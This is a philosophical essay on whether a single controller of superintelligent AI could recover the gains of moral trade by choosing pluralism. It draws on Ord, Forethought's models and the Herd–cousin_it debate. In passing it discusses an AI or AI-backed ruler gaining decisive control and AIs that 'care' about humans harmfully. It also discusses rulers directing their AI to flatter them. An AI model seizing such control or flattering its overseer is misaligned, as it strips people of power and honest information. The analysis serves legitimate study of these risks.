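# Could a Single Controller Recover the Gains of Moral Trade by Choosing Pluralism?

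## Moral trade and the question of a single controller

Moral trade is an exchange after which each party believes, based on its own moral view, that the world is better or that its duties are better met. The philosopher Toby Ord introduced the idea in *Moral Trade* (2015) as a way for people who disagree about ethics to cooperate without first settling the disagreement. Later writers have applied it to the distant future, when groups with different values might bargain over most of the resources that humanity ever reaches.

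Moral trade requires several parties who each have something to trade. A single controller is a person, group or AI system with enough power that no one else can overrule its decisions about resources. Stefan Torges, writing for the research organisation Forethought, warns that unconstrained control over sufficiently powerful AI could give one person or a small group a decisive strategic advantage, a lead that nobody else could contest. Under a single controller, nobody else has anything to bargain with, so the trades do not happen. The controller could still choose pluralism, an arrangement in which many people or value systems each direct some of the resources. It is an open question whether pluralism chosen this way would achieve what trade would have.

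### How moral trade works

Ord's main example concerns two friends. Victoria is a vegetarian because of the suffering of animals in the meat industry. Paul gives a tenth of his income to charities that work in poor countries, and he thinks that animals have no moral standing. They agree that Paul will give up meat and Victoria will give 1 percent of her income to fight poverty, up from about $100 a year. Neither would have made the change without the deal. By giving up meat, Paul moves several hundred dollars a year to the poor, and Victoria roughly doubles her effect on animal suffering at a modest cost.

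Paul and Victoria made this deal without either persuading the other. Paul still thinks that animals do not matter, and if Victoria had changed his mind, they would have had nothing to trade. Ord defines moral trade as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views, which distinguishes it from ordinary trade. Two charity directors who swap a car for a website redesign may both think the swap makes the world better, but they trade because they need different things, and they would do so even if they agreed about everything in ethics.

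People can trade even on the issue that divides them. Rebecca is about to give $1,000 to a gun rights charity and Christopher $1,000 to a gun control charity, so their donations would more or less cancel out. Both would rather see the $2,000 go to Oxfam, so they agree to send it there.

Ord plots the options open to two parties on a graph, with one axis for how good an option is on each party's view. An option is Pareto optimal if no other option is better on one view and at least as good on the other. One point on the graph is the default, which is what happens if there is no deal, and each party refuses anything it considers worse than the default. Suppose, for illustration, that two people each rate an afternoon alone on their own project (the default) at 1, an afternoon together on their own project at 3, and an afternoon together on the other's project at 0.8. Each would refuse to spend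 the afternoon on the other's project, but both would accept a coin toss between the two projects, because it is worth 1.9 to each in expectation. They might also both accept a side payment, in which the person whose project they choose redirects some charitable giving to a cause the other prefers.

The default matters a great deal once there is a controller, because the other side then has no outcome to fall back on if it finds the offer too low. Ord points out that the theory of moral uncertainty, which is about how a person should act when unsure which moral view is right, compares options in much the same way as moral trade but has no counterpart to the default. A controller's position looks more like that of the uncertain person than like Victoria's or Paul's.

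Moral trade is rare today, and Ord attributes much of this to the difficulty of trust. Victoria has to trust that Paul is keeping to his diet, and also that he would not have become a vegetarian anyway. Contracts and escrow help with the first kind of trust, but contract law seems unable to help with the second, which Ord calls counterfactual trust. This is partly why he doubts that the gains from moral trade could match those from ordinary trade.

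### Where the gains come from

Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), are more hopeful. They expect superintelligent AI to make binding contracts possible and deals very easy to find and negotiate, and they think the gains could be enormous, provided threats do not destroy them. Binding contracts would address the problem of broken promises, but it is less clear that they would help with counterfactual trust.

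The parties could trade because they differ in several ways. They may want different kinds of resources, as when one group looks for rocky planets in the habitable zone and another wants to preserve especially beautiful regions of space. They may care about location, so that people attached to our own solar system trade away distant galaxies to people who do not mind where their resources are. They may also differ on timing, and a group that wants to benefit people now alive will give something up to have goods early. Some risks will remain however good the technology. For example, it may be impossible to know whether aliens have already settled a distant galaxy, and a group that dislikes gambles can trade its claim on that galaxy to one that tolerates them. Differing forecasts, a familiar motive for trade, would matter less because investors with superintelligent advisers would disagree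 less often about the future.

How much the parties gain depends mostly on how value grows with resources. Values are linear if each further unit of resources is worth as much as the last, and satiable if a limited amount of resources satisfies them almost completely. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a society in which most people hold common-sense moral views and think a flourishing civilisation of a familiar kind achieves most of what is worth achieving. A smaller group are total utilitarians, who want the largest possible sum of wellbeing. The majority takes the Milky Way and the utilitarians take all the other reachable galaxies. Each group gets a future very close to the best possible by its own standards, even if the utilitarians began as a small minority.

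The arrangement works because the majority gives up things it has almost no use for. How many people would be this easy to satisfy is less clear. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025), writing with Moorhouse, finds that many views with a ceiling on value are demanding. If the ceiling applies to the universe as a whole, and the universe is huge, then humanity contributes so little of the total that the view is linear for practical purposes.

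Other views put a low ceiling on the good that humanity can add but count bad things separately. Suppose that, on one such view, a single flourishing solar system gets at least halfway to the ceiling, and bad things weigh as much as good ones. About 10²² stars lie within humanity's possible reach. If just one solar system among them went badly, that would cancel at least half of all the value that good things could ever add. People with this view could not simply take the Milky Way and leave the rest to others, because they would care a good deal about what those others did with it.

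Wealth may also change the mix of altruistic and self-interested spending. As people grow richer, they satisfy the desires that are quickly met and spend more on whatever they can keep wanting. That might be altruistic causes, but it might equally be more copies of themselves or more galaxies to own.

When both sides have linear values, neither has spare territory to give away. The remaining hope is that their values are resource-compatible, meaning that the same resources can largely satisfy both. Suppose one side is hedonist and cares only about pleasant experience, while the other cares mainly about wisdom. Each side's ideal world might be nearly worthless to the other, yet they could build a society whose members are both very happy and very wise. Moorhouse and MacAskill call such a joint use of resources a hybrid good.

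Simple arithmetic limits what hybrid goods can do. Suppose that *n* parties with linear values hold equal shares and that none sees any worth in the others' projects. Alone, each achieves 1/*n* of the most it could want. If they pool everything in a hybrid that scores a fraction *h* of the maximum on every view, each achieves *h*, so the gain is a factor of *nh*. Two parties can therefore at most double their value, and if the best available hybrid scores only 40 percent they do better apart. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) makes the same point: a hundredfold gain would need a hybrid close to ideal for a hundred value systems at once, which in most cases probably does not exist. (Goods that nearly everyone values a little offer another route.)

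Similar moral views do not always combine well. Two people who both value worship but pray to different gods may have less to offer each other than they have to offer an environmentalist.

### Why concentrated power gets in the way

Moral trade can spread the benefits of a moral view only if someone with resources already holds that view. This is why Moorhouse and MacAskill list concentrated power among the main obstacles to a very good future. The fewer people hold power, the less likely it is that any of them holds the correct view. On their account, a minority as small as one in a million might be enough for trade to work.

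Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* gives rough estimates of how much of the possible value is achieved with different numbers of powerholders. Its model has three types of people: "bodhisattvas", who hold the correct values and want to fill the universe with what those values favour; "rivals", who want the same resources for something incompatible; and "easygoers", whose wants can be fully met with limited resources. Easygoers bid for the Milky Way and its neighbourhood, and the other two types split the rest, so the share of possible value achieved is the number of bodhisattvas divided by the total number of bodhisattvas and rivals. If bodhisattvas and rivals each make up one person in 10,000, a single randomly chosen powerholder yields an expected 0.01 percent of the possible value. A thousand powerholders yield about 9 percent and ten thousand about 43 percent, after which the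 figure levels off at half.

The inputs are guesses, and the estimated share of bodhisattvas ranges from one person in four to one in a million. At one in four, a lone ruler would not be such a terrible bet. The model also treats powerholders as random draws from humanity, but people who seize power together tend to be alike.

One way to resist the worry is to say that a controller would find the right values without help, which would make pluralism unnecessary. Moorhouse and MacAskill report that a surprising number of people who read their drafts thought that even a global dictator, under the right conditions, would work out what is valuable and pursue it, but they doubt it themselves. If there is a correct morality independent of anyone's opinion, it may well look alien, and a ruler could learn it and not care. If there is none, nothing makes different people reach the same values on reflection.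 Even two convinced utilitarians could disagree about which experiences are best and which kinds of mind produce them most efficiently.

The other way is to doubt that a controller will ever exist. *Liberalism Forever* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) observes that no institution has ever had uncontested military and economic dominance, and that elections, separated powers and individual rights all work against it. The paper adds that early holdings need not decide final ones, because markets rearrange them. For example, it notes that Rockefeller and Carnegie had enormous head starts in oil and steel, but neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates world markets today. This is a fair reason to think a controller less likely, but it offers little comfort if one appears. Markets rearrange holdings because owners want what other people can offer and because rivals can invent substitutes, and a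 controller could end both conditions.

The controller could still choose to supply the missing diversity. It might give resources to people whose values differ from its own, or keep the resources and look for the missing values itself. Forethought describes "superreflectors", who would tell their AI systems to build the strongest version of every known value system and to invent millions of new ones. It guesses that between one person in ten and one in 10,000 would do this. Even if the figure is one in ten, a given controller probably would not.

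### What "recovering the gains" could mean

Whether choice can replace trade depends on whose values do the measuring.

By its own values, the controller may have very little to recover, because it already holds everything and nobody can offer it resources it lacks. It could still gain if it has several values that conflict. In a similar example from Ord, Alex wants to fly to Paris but worries about the climate, and finds that flying and offsetting twice the carbon is better on both counts than staying at home. Ord calls this intrapersonal moral trade, though he leaves it outside his formal definition. A controller could gain from pluralism in the same way if it cares about other people's freedom or suspects its own values are mistaken, but not if it cares about a single thing and feels sure of it.

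There is far more to gain by the values of everyone affected, and much of it would take few resources. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that a small fraction of all resources could bring about a future that many people with satiable values would consider near-best. But the total gain is hard to measure, and Ord sees no clear way to add up improvements across moral views that disagree about how large those improvements are. MacAskill suggests measuring the extra resources each party would have needed, without trade, to do as well by its own values. This assumes that each party held something before trading. Under a controller, somebody has to pick the baseline, which might be equal shares, what people owned before the controller took over, or nothing at all, in which case even the smallest handout would count as a gain.

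The last standard is the correct moral view, though nobody knows which view that is. As Ord says, moral trade guarantees an improvement only by the traders' own views. It could make things worse by the views of outsiders or by the correct view, although he thinks this unlikely because people's moral views probably cluster somewhere near the truth. For a controller, the size of the shares matters a great deal by this standard. Suppose it gives equal shares to 1,000 groups, and 900 of them have satiable values that a small fraction of a share would almost fully satisfy. The division is close to perfect by the values of those 900. But if the correct view is linear, belongs to one of the other 100 groups, and happens not to be served by anyone else's projects, the world reaches only a thousandth of its potential. If the 900 groups pass on what they don't need to the other 100 in equal parts,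 that rises to about a hundredth. A controller that happened to hold the correct view and kept everything would do far better by this standard, but would leave nearly everyone else with nothing.

Four questions follow. First, would a controller want to give shares away at all? Second, if so, how could it divide the resources and let people exchange them, given that they cannot bargain with it as equals? Third, would the division last, since whoever can grant a share can usually take it back? Fourth, if it did last, would it matter in itself that people held their shares because a controller had chosen to grant them, and not because they could have insisted on them?

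## What one decision-maker would buy, compared with many who trade

Most people would like extreme poverty to end, whoever pays for it, though most care much more about their own lives. A consensus good, or moral public good, is something that nearly everyone values a little for moral reasons, while an idiosyncratic good is something that only one person or a small group values. When people want both kinds, trade can bring very large gains even if all their values are linear, which is the case where hybrid goods help least.

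Forethought imagines a million people who each own a distant galaxy. They can fill it with simulations of themselves ("self-sims") or with "consensium", a made-up name for whatever best satisfies the values they share, perhaps civilisations of happy people. Each person values self-sims a thousand times as much as consensium and cares nothing for anyone else's self-sims. Without an agreement, they all make self-sims. If they all agree to make consensium, each person values a galaxy's contents a thousandth as much but has a million such galaxies to value instead of one, so the outcome is a thousand times better by each person's own values.

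In *Moral public goods*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2020) made a similar argument about a kingdom with a thousand nobles and a million peasants. Each noble earns as much as 10,000 peasants, and cares roughly as much about himself as about all the peasants together. Welfare rises with the logarithm of income, so a dollar does 10,000 times as much for a peasant as for a noble. But a noble cares a million times less about any one peasant than about himself, so he keeps his dollar. If all nobles are taxed, however, each dollar he pays raises a thousand for the peasants, and he values their gain at about ten times his own loss. The nobles would therefore all favour taxing themselves until their total income had fallen to roughly the peasants' total income.

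In 1962, before the idea had a name, Milton Friedman wrote that people might all be willing to help the poor, provided everyone else did. Forethought credits him with spotting the problem first. It also notes the irony that Christiano was arguing against a book by Friedman's son David, who had overlooked the problem.

### Three ways to spend $100 trillion

Forethought's main model, which MacAskill developed with Tom Davidson and Mia Taylor, gives everyone the same utility function:

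u = √x + 0.025y + (5 × 10⁻¹²)g

Here *u* is how good the outcome is by one person's values. The first term covers basics, such as food, shelter and personal luxuries, and *x* is what the person spends on them. The square root means each further dollar adds less than the last. The second term covers self-sims, where *y* is the person's own spending and every dollar adds the same amount. In the third term, *g* is the total everyone spends on consensium. Each dollar of it adds the same very small amount to everyone's *u*.

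The model has $100 trillion to spend and ten billion people. In the first case, one controller owns all the money. After it has spent x dollars on basics, the next dollar of basics adds 1/(2√x) units, while a dollar of self-sims adds 0.025. These are equal at x = 400, so the controller spends $400 on basics. It buys no consensium, because a dollar of consensium adds only a five-billionth of what a dollar of self-sims adds. The rest of the money goes to self-sims.

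If ten billion people have $10,000 each and cannot coordinate, each spends $400 on basics and $9,600 on self-sims.

Suppose a tax or an agreement makes everyone else match each dollar a person puts into consensium. Each dollar then brings ten billion dollars of consensium, worth 0.05 units to the person who gave it. This is twice the return on self-sims, so nobody buys them. It is also better than spending another dollar on basics once √x reaches 10, so each person spends $100 on basics and the other $9,900 on consensium.

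| Arrangement | Basics | Self-sims | Consensium | Units of *u* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One controller | $400 | nearly $100 trillion | $0 | about 2.5 trillion (controller) |
| Even split, no coordination | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 | 260 each |
| Even split, with coordination | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion | 505 each |

Forethought describes coordination as a 99.99999999 percent discount on consensium. A single controller always pays full price because nobody else has money to match its spending.

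Dividing the money among a few people would not lead them to buy consensium. Since each person values self-sims five billion times as much as consensium, at least five billion people have to take part before anyone wants the deal. Four billion people would buy no consensium, even with a perfect tax system. The ratio is only an illustration. Forethought thinks ratios of a few thousand or a few million are quite plausible, and ratios of a few billion somewhat plausible.

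Forethought's later essay on moral diversity expresses more doubt about the extreme ratios. A preference that weak may be hard to tell apart from no preference. People who care so little about a universal good could probably also get a better deal with a smaller group that shares more of their tastes. The essay's best guess is that the consensus good is worth between one millionth as much as the idiosyncratic one and just as much, with the probability spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. On that guess, a thousand holders would have an even chance of being enough for a deal, and a million would nearly always be enough.

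Even then, somebody has to organise the deal. Forethought favours governments with the power to tax, because voluntary contracts tempt each person to let the others pay.

### What the controller would lose

Forethought compares what people buy under each arrangement, but not how well each arrangement satisfies their values. So the last column of the table and the calculations in this part are not Forethought's, though they use its function.

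A sole controller gets 20 units from $400 of basics and 0.025 from each remaining dollar, about 2.5 trillion units in all. In the uncoordinated split, each person gets 20 units from basics and 240 from self-sims, for a total of 260. In the coordinated split, each gets 10 from basics and 495 from $99 trillion of consensium, for a total of 505. Coordination therefore nearly doubles the score of someone who starts with an equal share, but a controller who moved to the same arrangement would fall from about 2.5 trillion units to 505.

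The million-galaxy example gives a similar result. If one galaxy of self-sims is worth 1 to its owner, a person who owned all the galaxies would get a million from self-sims and only a thousand from consensium. Switching from self-sims to consensium would therefore make a sole owner a thousand times worse off, even though it makes each of a million equal owners a thousand times better off.

Trade in consensus goods benefits people who start with equal shares, but even cleverer bargaining would not make it worthwhile for someone who starts with everything. If all $100 trillion went into consensium, it would be worth only 500 units to any one person, so someone who can get much more than that alone has no reason to join. Anyone who starts with more than $19,800, a little under twice an equal share, does better by spending it on themselves than by joining the coordinated even split.

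The winners could compensate the controller only with the resources it has just given them. Added up over ten billion people, the coordinated split comes to about 5 trillion units, twice the controller's old score, if it makes sense to add units across people at all. In an ordinary negotiation, a surplus that large would leave room for a side payment. Here, if the controller takes back half of the resources, it recovers about half its old score, and only by spending that half on itself.

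A small gift would be far cheaper. For 1 percent of its wealth, the controller could give each of ten billion people $100 for basics, which would be worth 10 units to each of them. But under this function, nobody values another person's basics, so the controller would not make even this gift. It would if the function placed enough value on other people's basics.

The controller could also produce the best row of the table without any trade. It could give everyone $100 for basics and spend the rest on consensium itself, and the other people would be as well off as if they had struck the deal. It would need to know what people share a taste for, which is a separate problem. But even if it knew, its own preferences would stop it. (Forethought thinks that evidential cooperation, in which an agent treats its own choice as evidence about what similar agents elsewhere will do, could give even a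 dictator a reason to buy consensium.)

### When values take other forms

These results depend heavily on linear preferences. If returns to both kinds of good diminish, a single decision-maker looks much better, at least as a buyer of consensus goods. A person who owns everything soon satisfies their strong personal wants and has money left for consensus goods. If the same money were divided among many people, they would spend more of it on their own personal wants first.

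Forethought analyzes functions of the form xᵃ + kgᵇ, where *a* and *b* are between 0 and 1 and *k* is the weight on the consensus good. It finds that many uncoordinated people spend the least on consensus goods, one decision-maker spends more, and many coordinated people spend the most.

The gaps can be large. To illustrate with our own numbers, let total resources *B* be 1,000, the number of people *N* be 100, *a* and *b* each be one half, and *k* be 0.1. Uncoordinated people then spend about 0.1 in total on the consensus good, a sole owner spends about 10, and coordinated people spend 500. A sole owner who moved to the coordinated split would fall from about 32 units of value to 4.5. That loss is serious, but far smaller than a fall from trillions to hundreds.

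Spreading wealth may also not be enough without coordination. *On the private provision of public goods* (Bergstrom, Blume and Varian, 1986) shows that when people decide separately how much to give, a small redistribution among those who already contribute leaves the total unchanged. A larger one can change the total because it changes who contributes. A controller who hands out shares and leaves the recipients to act separately may therefore see very little given to the consensus good.

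Because of diminishing returns, a single king in Christiano's kingdom would redistribute as much as a thousand nobles who had agreed to tax themselves. Suppose the king, a case Christiano does not consider, takes the income of all thousand nobles and, like each of them, cares as much about himself as about all the peasants together. A dollar then does ten million times as much for a peasant as for the king, who cares only a million times less about each peasant than about himself. He would therefore give money away voluntarily until his income equaled the peasants' combined income.

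There is even a case where one decision-maker buys more of the consensus good than either kind of crowd. Forethought gives the function

u = min(1, x) + kg

with *k* between 0 and 1. The first term means that one unit of resources satisfies a person's private wants completely, and anything beyond that adds nothing. Again let *B* be 1,000 and *N* be 100, and now let *k* be 0.005. A sole owner spends 1 on private wants and the other 999 on the consensus good. A hundred coordinated people could make each unit of giving count a hundred times over, but that comes to only 0.5, which is less than the 1 they get from a unit of private spending. Each satisfies their private wants first, and together they spend 900 on the consensus good. Without coordination they spend the same 900.

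The sole owner comes out 99 units ahead because the other 99 people get nothing for themselves. If *B* were a million, the gap would still be 99 units and would hardly matter. The advantage is significant only when resources are scarce compared with what people need, which is when leaving people with nothing is hardest to defend. The owner also loses little by choosing pluralism. It has 5.995 units when it keeps everything and 5.5 in the even split, while each of the others rises from 4.995 to 5.5.

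People might also spend a fixed fraction of their resources on consensus goods, whatever the price. Forethought thinks this matches much of today's behaviour, since people rarely give a much larger share of their income after learning that some charities do far more good per dollar than they had believed. Moorhouse and MacAskill of Forethought estimate that billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, roughly 6 percent of the $800 billion they could draw as income without touching their capital. If everyone kept to 6 percent, neither coordination nor the distribution of wealth would change the total spent on consensus goods. A controller with $100 trillion would spend $6 trillion on them, and ten billion people with equal shares of that sum would together spend the same amount.

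A person might behave like this if two parts of them bargained over the budget, one caring only about idiosyncratic goods and the other only about consensus goods. With suitable functions for the two parts, the bargain gives each a constant fraction. But Forethought points out that the second part values what this person spends, rather than what society spends in total, so the good is no longer really public. The fraction stays constant only if returns diminish in the same way for both parts. If the private part has logarithmic values and the moral part has linear ones, richer people spend a larger fraction on consensus goods.

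One of Forethought's arguments for linear preferences is that great wealth soon exhausts every want that has a limit. This applies well to a single controller. Another is that people with satiable values may end up with few resources because they sell distant galaxies to people with linear values. This applies poorly, because a controller need not have gained its position by trading galaxies. How it gained that position may be better evidence of its preferences.

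More spending on consensus goods is an improvement only if the goods are worth having. People might agree to punish wrongdoers too harshly, or to leave vast regions of space as nature preserves, which in Forethought's view would be worth less than private enjoyment. They might also prefer a narrower deal. Suppose a nationalist values their nation's benefit at a hundredth of their own self-sims and consensium at a ten-thousandth. To them, a deal with a billion fellow nationals is worth ten million times as much as one unit of self-sims, while a deal with all ten billion people is worth only one million times as much. The nationalist will choose the national deal, so trade may move resources towards more widely shared goods but stop well before those that everybody shares.

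### Rare people with the right values

Consensus goods matter most when many people want all the resources they can get. Forethought's model of bodhisattvas, rivals and easygoers covers the opposite case, in which hardly anyone cares about distant galaxies. Its estimates come from a short formula.

Let *p* be the rate of bodhisattvas, who hold the correct values, and *q* the rate of rivals, who compete with them for resources. Draw *N* powerholders at random. The chance that none of them is of either type is (1 − p − q)ᴺ, and in that case the distant galaxies contribute nothing. Otherwise the bodhisattvas and rivals who turned up split the galaxies equally. Each member of that group is a bodhisattva with probability p/(p + q), so this is also the bodhisattvas' expected share, however large the group. The expected fraction of possible value is therefore

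[1 − (1 − p − q)ᴺ] × p/(p + q)

With *p* and *q* both at one in 10,000, one powerholder achieves 0.01 percent, a hundred achieve about 1 percent, and ten thousand achieve 43 percent. At first, each extra person adds roughly a one in 10,000 chance of finding a bodhisattva. Once at least one bodhisattva or rival is almost certain to be present, adding people makes the outcome less variable but no better on average. If rivals are much more common than bodhisattvas, the average levels off sooner and at a much lower value.

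A small random group is more likely than a large one to contain nobody with the correct values, but also more likely to contain an unusually high proportion of such people. The expected proportion is the same for a group of any size, and only the variance changes. The risk that a small group will miss the correct values therefore doesn't fully explain these numbers. Concentrating power among random people is bad in expectation only if value is concave in the share of power that good values hold, so that 10 percent of power achieves less than ten times as much as 1 percent. A reader made this point when MacAskill and Moorhouse summarised the argument of *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* (2025) on a forum, and one of the two replied that this was what they had meant.

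In Forethought's model, trade makes value concave in the bodhisattvas' share of power. If one person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva, a lone ruler has a one in 10,000 chance of being a bodhisattva and achieving all possible value. A billion equal powerholders would almost certainly include bodhisattvas, who would together hold about 0.01 percent of the power. Without trade, both arrangements would achieve 0.01 percent of the possible value on average. With trade, the easygoers give up the distant galaxies, and the bodhisattvas achieve half of all possible value with their 0.01 percent of the power, so giving them the rest of the power could at most double the value achieved.

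The essay's figure for the rate of bodhisattvas is the product of three guesses: that 0.1 to 50 percent of people are committed enough to doing good, that 10 to 50 percent of those would reflect in the right way, and that 1 to 100 percent of those would start from the right intuitions. The essay also leaves out some effects of diversity, such as how disagreement between equals may improve the way people reflect on their values.

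Having more powerholders also brings dangers. The essay adds a fourth type, "destroyers", and assumes that a single one reduces the value of the future to zero. A destroyer might trigger a physical disaster that spreads through space, or threaten to do so to extort concessions. If one person in a million were a destroyer, ten thousand powerholders would still achieve about 43 percent of the possible value, but a million would achieve only about 18 percent. The essay's guesses for this rate range from one in 10,000 to one in 100 million, which put the best number of powerholders at around ten thousand. One person is rather unlikely to be able to do so much damage, according to the essay, because others would probably see the danger coming and demand safeguards. Extortion may be harder to rule out, and in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, MacAskill called it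 his biggest worry about widely distributed power and trade.

The formula doesn't depend on how the powerholders got their shares, so a controller could in principle achieve the same result by choosing ten thousand people at random, giving them resources and letting them trade. It could also try to screen out destroyers, which a society of independent powerholders might find harder.

How much the controller would have to give up would depend on its type. A rival would lose most of what it wanted, much like the controller with linear values in the consensium model. An easygoer could keep the Milky Way and give away the rest while losing almost nothing it valued. With *p* and *q* at one in 10,000, a randomly chosen controller would be an easygoer 9,998 times out of 10,000. If every easygoer made that gift to ten thousand random people, the expected value under a single random controller would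 rise from 0.01 percent to about 43 percent.

A real controller would not be chosen at random, and people who seek total power may be unusually hard to satisfy. Even an easygoer might not give away distant galaxies that it has no use for, because it loses nothing by keeping them and its own values give it no reason to hand them over.

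## Why a controller might give shares away

A controller who cares even slightly about other people might give away what they do not need. Seth Herd's *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* (2026) argues that a ruler with absolute power could be generous while giving up very little. With artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than any human, the ruler could make everyone richer than kings just by ordering it, and most people care about strangers at least a little. Scott Alexander makes the same point half in jest in *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has pledged to give away 10 percent of his wealth. Alexander writes that if a few oligarchs end up owning everything, the worst you need fear is owning a terraformed moon in one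 of Amodei's galaxies.

The argument has four premises:

1. The controller cares at least slightly about other people.
2. It can satisfy its own wants with a small part of what it owns.
3. Giving away some of the rest therefore costs it almost nothing.
4. Nothing else it wants conflicts with giving.

If all four hold, the controller gives.

### Caring a little

Some optimists argue that superintelligent AIs will leave the Earth alone because the solar system is so large, without assuming that the AIs care about humans. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, replies that the Earth catches about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's light. The same fraction of the French businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is about $77, and Arnault will not send you $77 merely because he can afford it. Giving at random would not help either,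 because at $77 each he would run out of money before paying for three billion things, and there are far more possible things than that.

This shows that abundance achieves nothing without concern, but it doesn't apply to a controller that has some, as a human controller probably would. Herd's main example is late Russian serfdom, where he thinks nobles exploited their serfs mostly for money and rarely out of sadism. He infers that they gave the serfs' welfare a small but positive weight. The evidence is thin, since Herd says he learned everything he knows about the period by asking two AI models. It also partly counts against him, because by his account the abuses went on even though lower taxes and less forced labour would have reduced the nobles' comfort relatively little. So the argument works only if people behave quite differently once the sacrifice falls from small to almost nothing.

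An AI controller might care about people in a way that does them no good. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, imagines an AI that spends a billionth of the universe on "free people getting what they want". It might grant every wish, including the first one for humanity's destruction. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, or count nematodes as people and build a paradise for them. Its other preferences would also interfere with how it treated people. People who love nature might remove mosquitoes and parasites from it if they could, and an AI that wanted to preserve humans might similarly edit them.

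A human controller would at least understand what people mean by a good life, but might still prefer other recipients. The pseudonymous writer cousin_it, Herd's opponent in a published debate, points out that a ruler with plenty to spare could create new creatures to be generous to, or keep some of us and discard the rest.

### When giving is cheap

How much value a controller gives up by making a gift depends on how value, by its own lights, grows with its wealth. Suppose it plans a gift of fixed size, such as enough to keep everyone on Earth comfortable, and then becomes a hundred times richer. If value grows with the logarithm of wealth, the controller now gives up about a hundredth as much value as before. If value grows with the square root, it gives up about a tenth as much. If value grows linearly, it gives up exactly as much as before.

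With diminishing returns, very weak concern for others can produce a very large gift. Suppose a controller with $100 trillion gets √x units of value from spending x dollars on itself, and one hundred-thousandth as much from spending x dollars on any one of ten billion other people. It will give until another dollar for any of them is worth no more to it than another dollar for itself. Each person then receives one ten-billionth of what the controller keeps (the square of the weight it gives them), so the ten billion gifts together equal what it keeps. It therefore gives away half of its money, or $5,000 per person. If the weight is one millionth, it gives away only about 1 percent, or $99 per person.

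If the controller's own values are linear instead, and its concern for others is unchanged, it gives each person money until the next dollar would do less weighted good than a dollar spent on itself. That point does not depend on how much the controller owns. If it comes at $1,000 per person, the controller gives away $10 trillion, which is 10 percent of a $100 trillion fortune but only 0.1 percent of one a hundred times larger. Such a controller might well end poverty, but it would keep almost all of the distant galaxies.

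Linear wants can be ordinary. Moorhouse and MacAskill of Forethought suggest that people might collect galaxies for their own sake, or want ever more shrines to themselves. Others might want grander works of art than a rival has. A controller with no rivals could easily satisfy that last want, since it could give away nearly half of everything and still own more than everyone else combined.

Today's rich do not seem to run out of things to want. Moorhouse and MacAskill report very little correlation between people's wealth and the proportion of it they give away, and within rich countries the correlation may be negative. This is only weak evidence about a controller, since billionaires still compete with one another and cannot yet buy everything they want.

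### Wants that conflict with giving

Some of a controller's goals may concern how other people behave. If it wants obedience, or wants everyone to follow its religion, it loses something whenever people can act without its approval. Greater wealth does not reduce that loss, because no amount of it can make a population both loyal and independent.

Herd accepts that this is a risk. A ruler might want adulation or active power, and might see interference with certain people or cultures as a minor flaw in an otherwise wonderful world. Herd doubts that a ruler would go as far as mind control, because most people would see it as evil and because he thinks forced admiration is much less appealing. One reader objected that many people who are already physically safe still worry about what others think of them, so a dictator would probably try to shape opinion. Herd answered that the simplest way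 to earn good opinions is to give people what they want. That seems less likely to work on a critic who wants an audience than on people who want comfort.

cousin_it worries about rulers who mean well. A ruler who wanted to help everyone, but saw the world through an ideology or a religion, might introduce conversion therapy for gay people or try to create a New Soviet Man. Such a ruler could satisfy the first three premises completely.

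Even if all four premises hold, they support a conclusion weaker than pluralism. Concern for people's welfare is a reason to give them health, comfort and long lives, but not to let them spend galaxies on projects that the controller finds pointless or repugnant. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that a future society might ban the highest goods. They compare this to the laws against MDMA and psychedelic drugs in most rich countries, which a hedonist could see as a ban on the best things money can buy. A controller could similarly give everyone a moon and forbid them to create digital minds on it. That might satisfy people with modest wants, but someone whose moral aims depended on creating digital minds would be unable to pursue them despite being very rich.

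Herd does not claim that a good outcome must be pluralist, and one of the futures he calls fairly good is locked into traditional values of some sort, with everyone happy. He also says that a ruler with superintelligent help would have no need to mistreat anyone for their resources, though he allows that refusing people an equal share of the galaxies might itself count as mistreatment. That exception is large, because those shares are most of what is at stake in moral trade.

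### Whether secure power makes people better

Herd also thinks that a controller's concern for others would probably grow. He blames the abuses of past rulers largely on competition and fear. Most monarchs risked death and torture for themselves and their families if they lost power. Their advisers also had strong reasons to mislead them. For example, a regional party chief assured the Soviet leader Khrushchev that he could triple meat production, then slaughtered so many animals that he crippled production for years. A ruler with a loyal superintelligence would have nothing to fear and could get the truth by asking. Herd says that secure power "probably purifies", because he expects decades or centuries of safety, honest advice and exposure to criticism to make a mildly kind person kinder.

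He puts the chance of a good or very good outcome under a single ruler at 90 to 99 percent, and the chance that a truly horrible person takes control at 1 to 10 percent. These are personal estimates, not derived from data or a model, and he calls his own guesses unreliable. He does not think a single ruler would be safe. He would prefer that nobody built such AI until people understood it better, and he defends concentrated power mainly as less dangerous than giving many people AI that can invent new weapons.

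cousin_it draws the opposite lesson from history, that subjects usually fare worse when power is more absolute and less accountable. King Leopold II was good to the Belgians and horrible to the Congolese at the same time, so his temperament alone cannot explain the difference. Herd blames the rubber trade, which would give a ruler with superintelligent AI no motive. The case cannot settle the matter, because Leopold had both more power over the Congolese and more to gain from abusing them. cousin_it adds that the early United States did not need the labour of Native Americans, and that this did not protect them. The settlers did want their land, however, so greed could explain that case too.

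Herd's case is weaker on honest advice. cousin_it argues that rulers have always wanted yes-men and will want a yes-man AI. Herd thinks that a superintelligence is unlikely to flatter by accident and that a ruler who asked for flattery would remember asking. But he concedes in a footnote that people tend to avoid those who raise painful questions, and that this will lead rulers to tell their AI to flatter them.

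One reader of Herd's essay said it amounted to excusing the powerful because they had hurt people for profit or pleasure and not out of pure sadism. The reader thought that a good person resists such temptations and that most past rulers did not. Herd replied that profit would no longer matter to someone whose AI could outproduce everyone else. That removes greed as a motive, but only other people can provide some of the pleasures rulers have taken by force, such as sex and submission.

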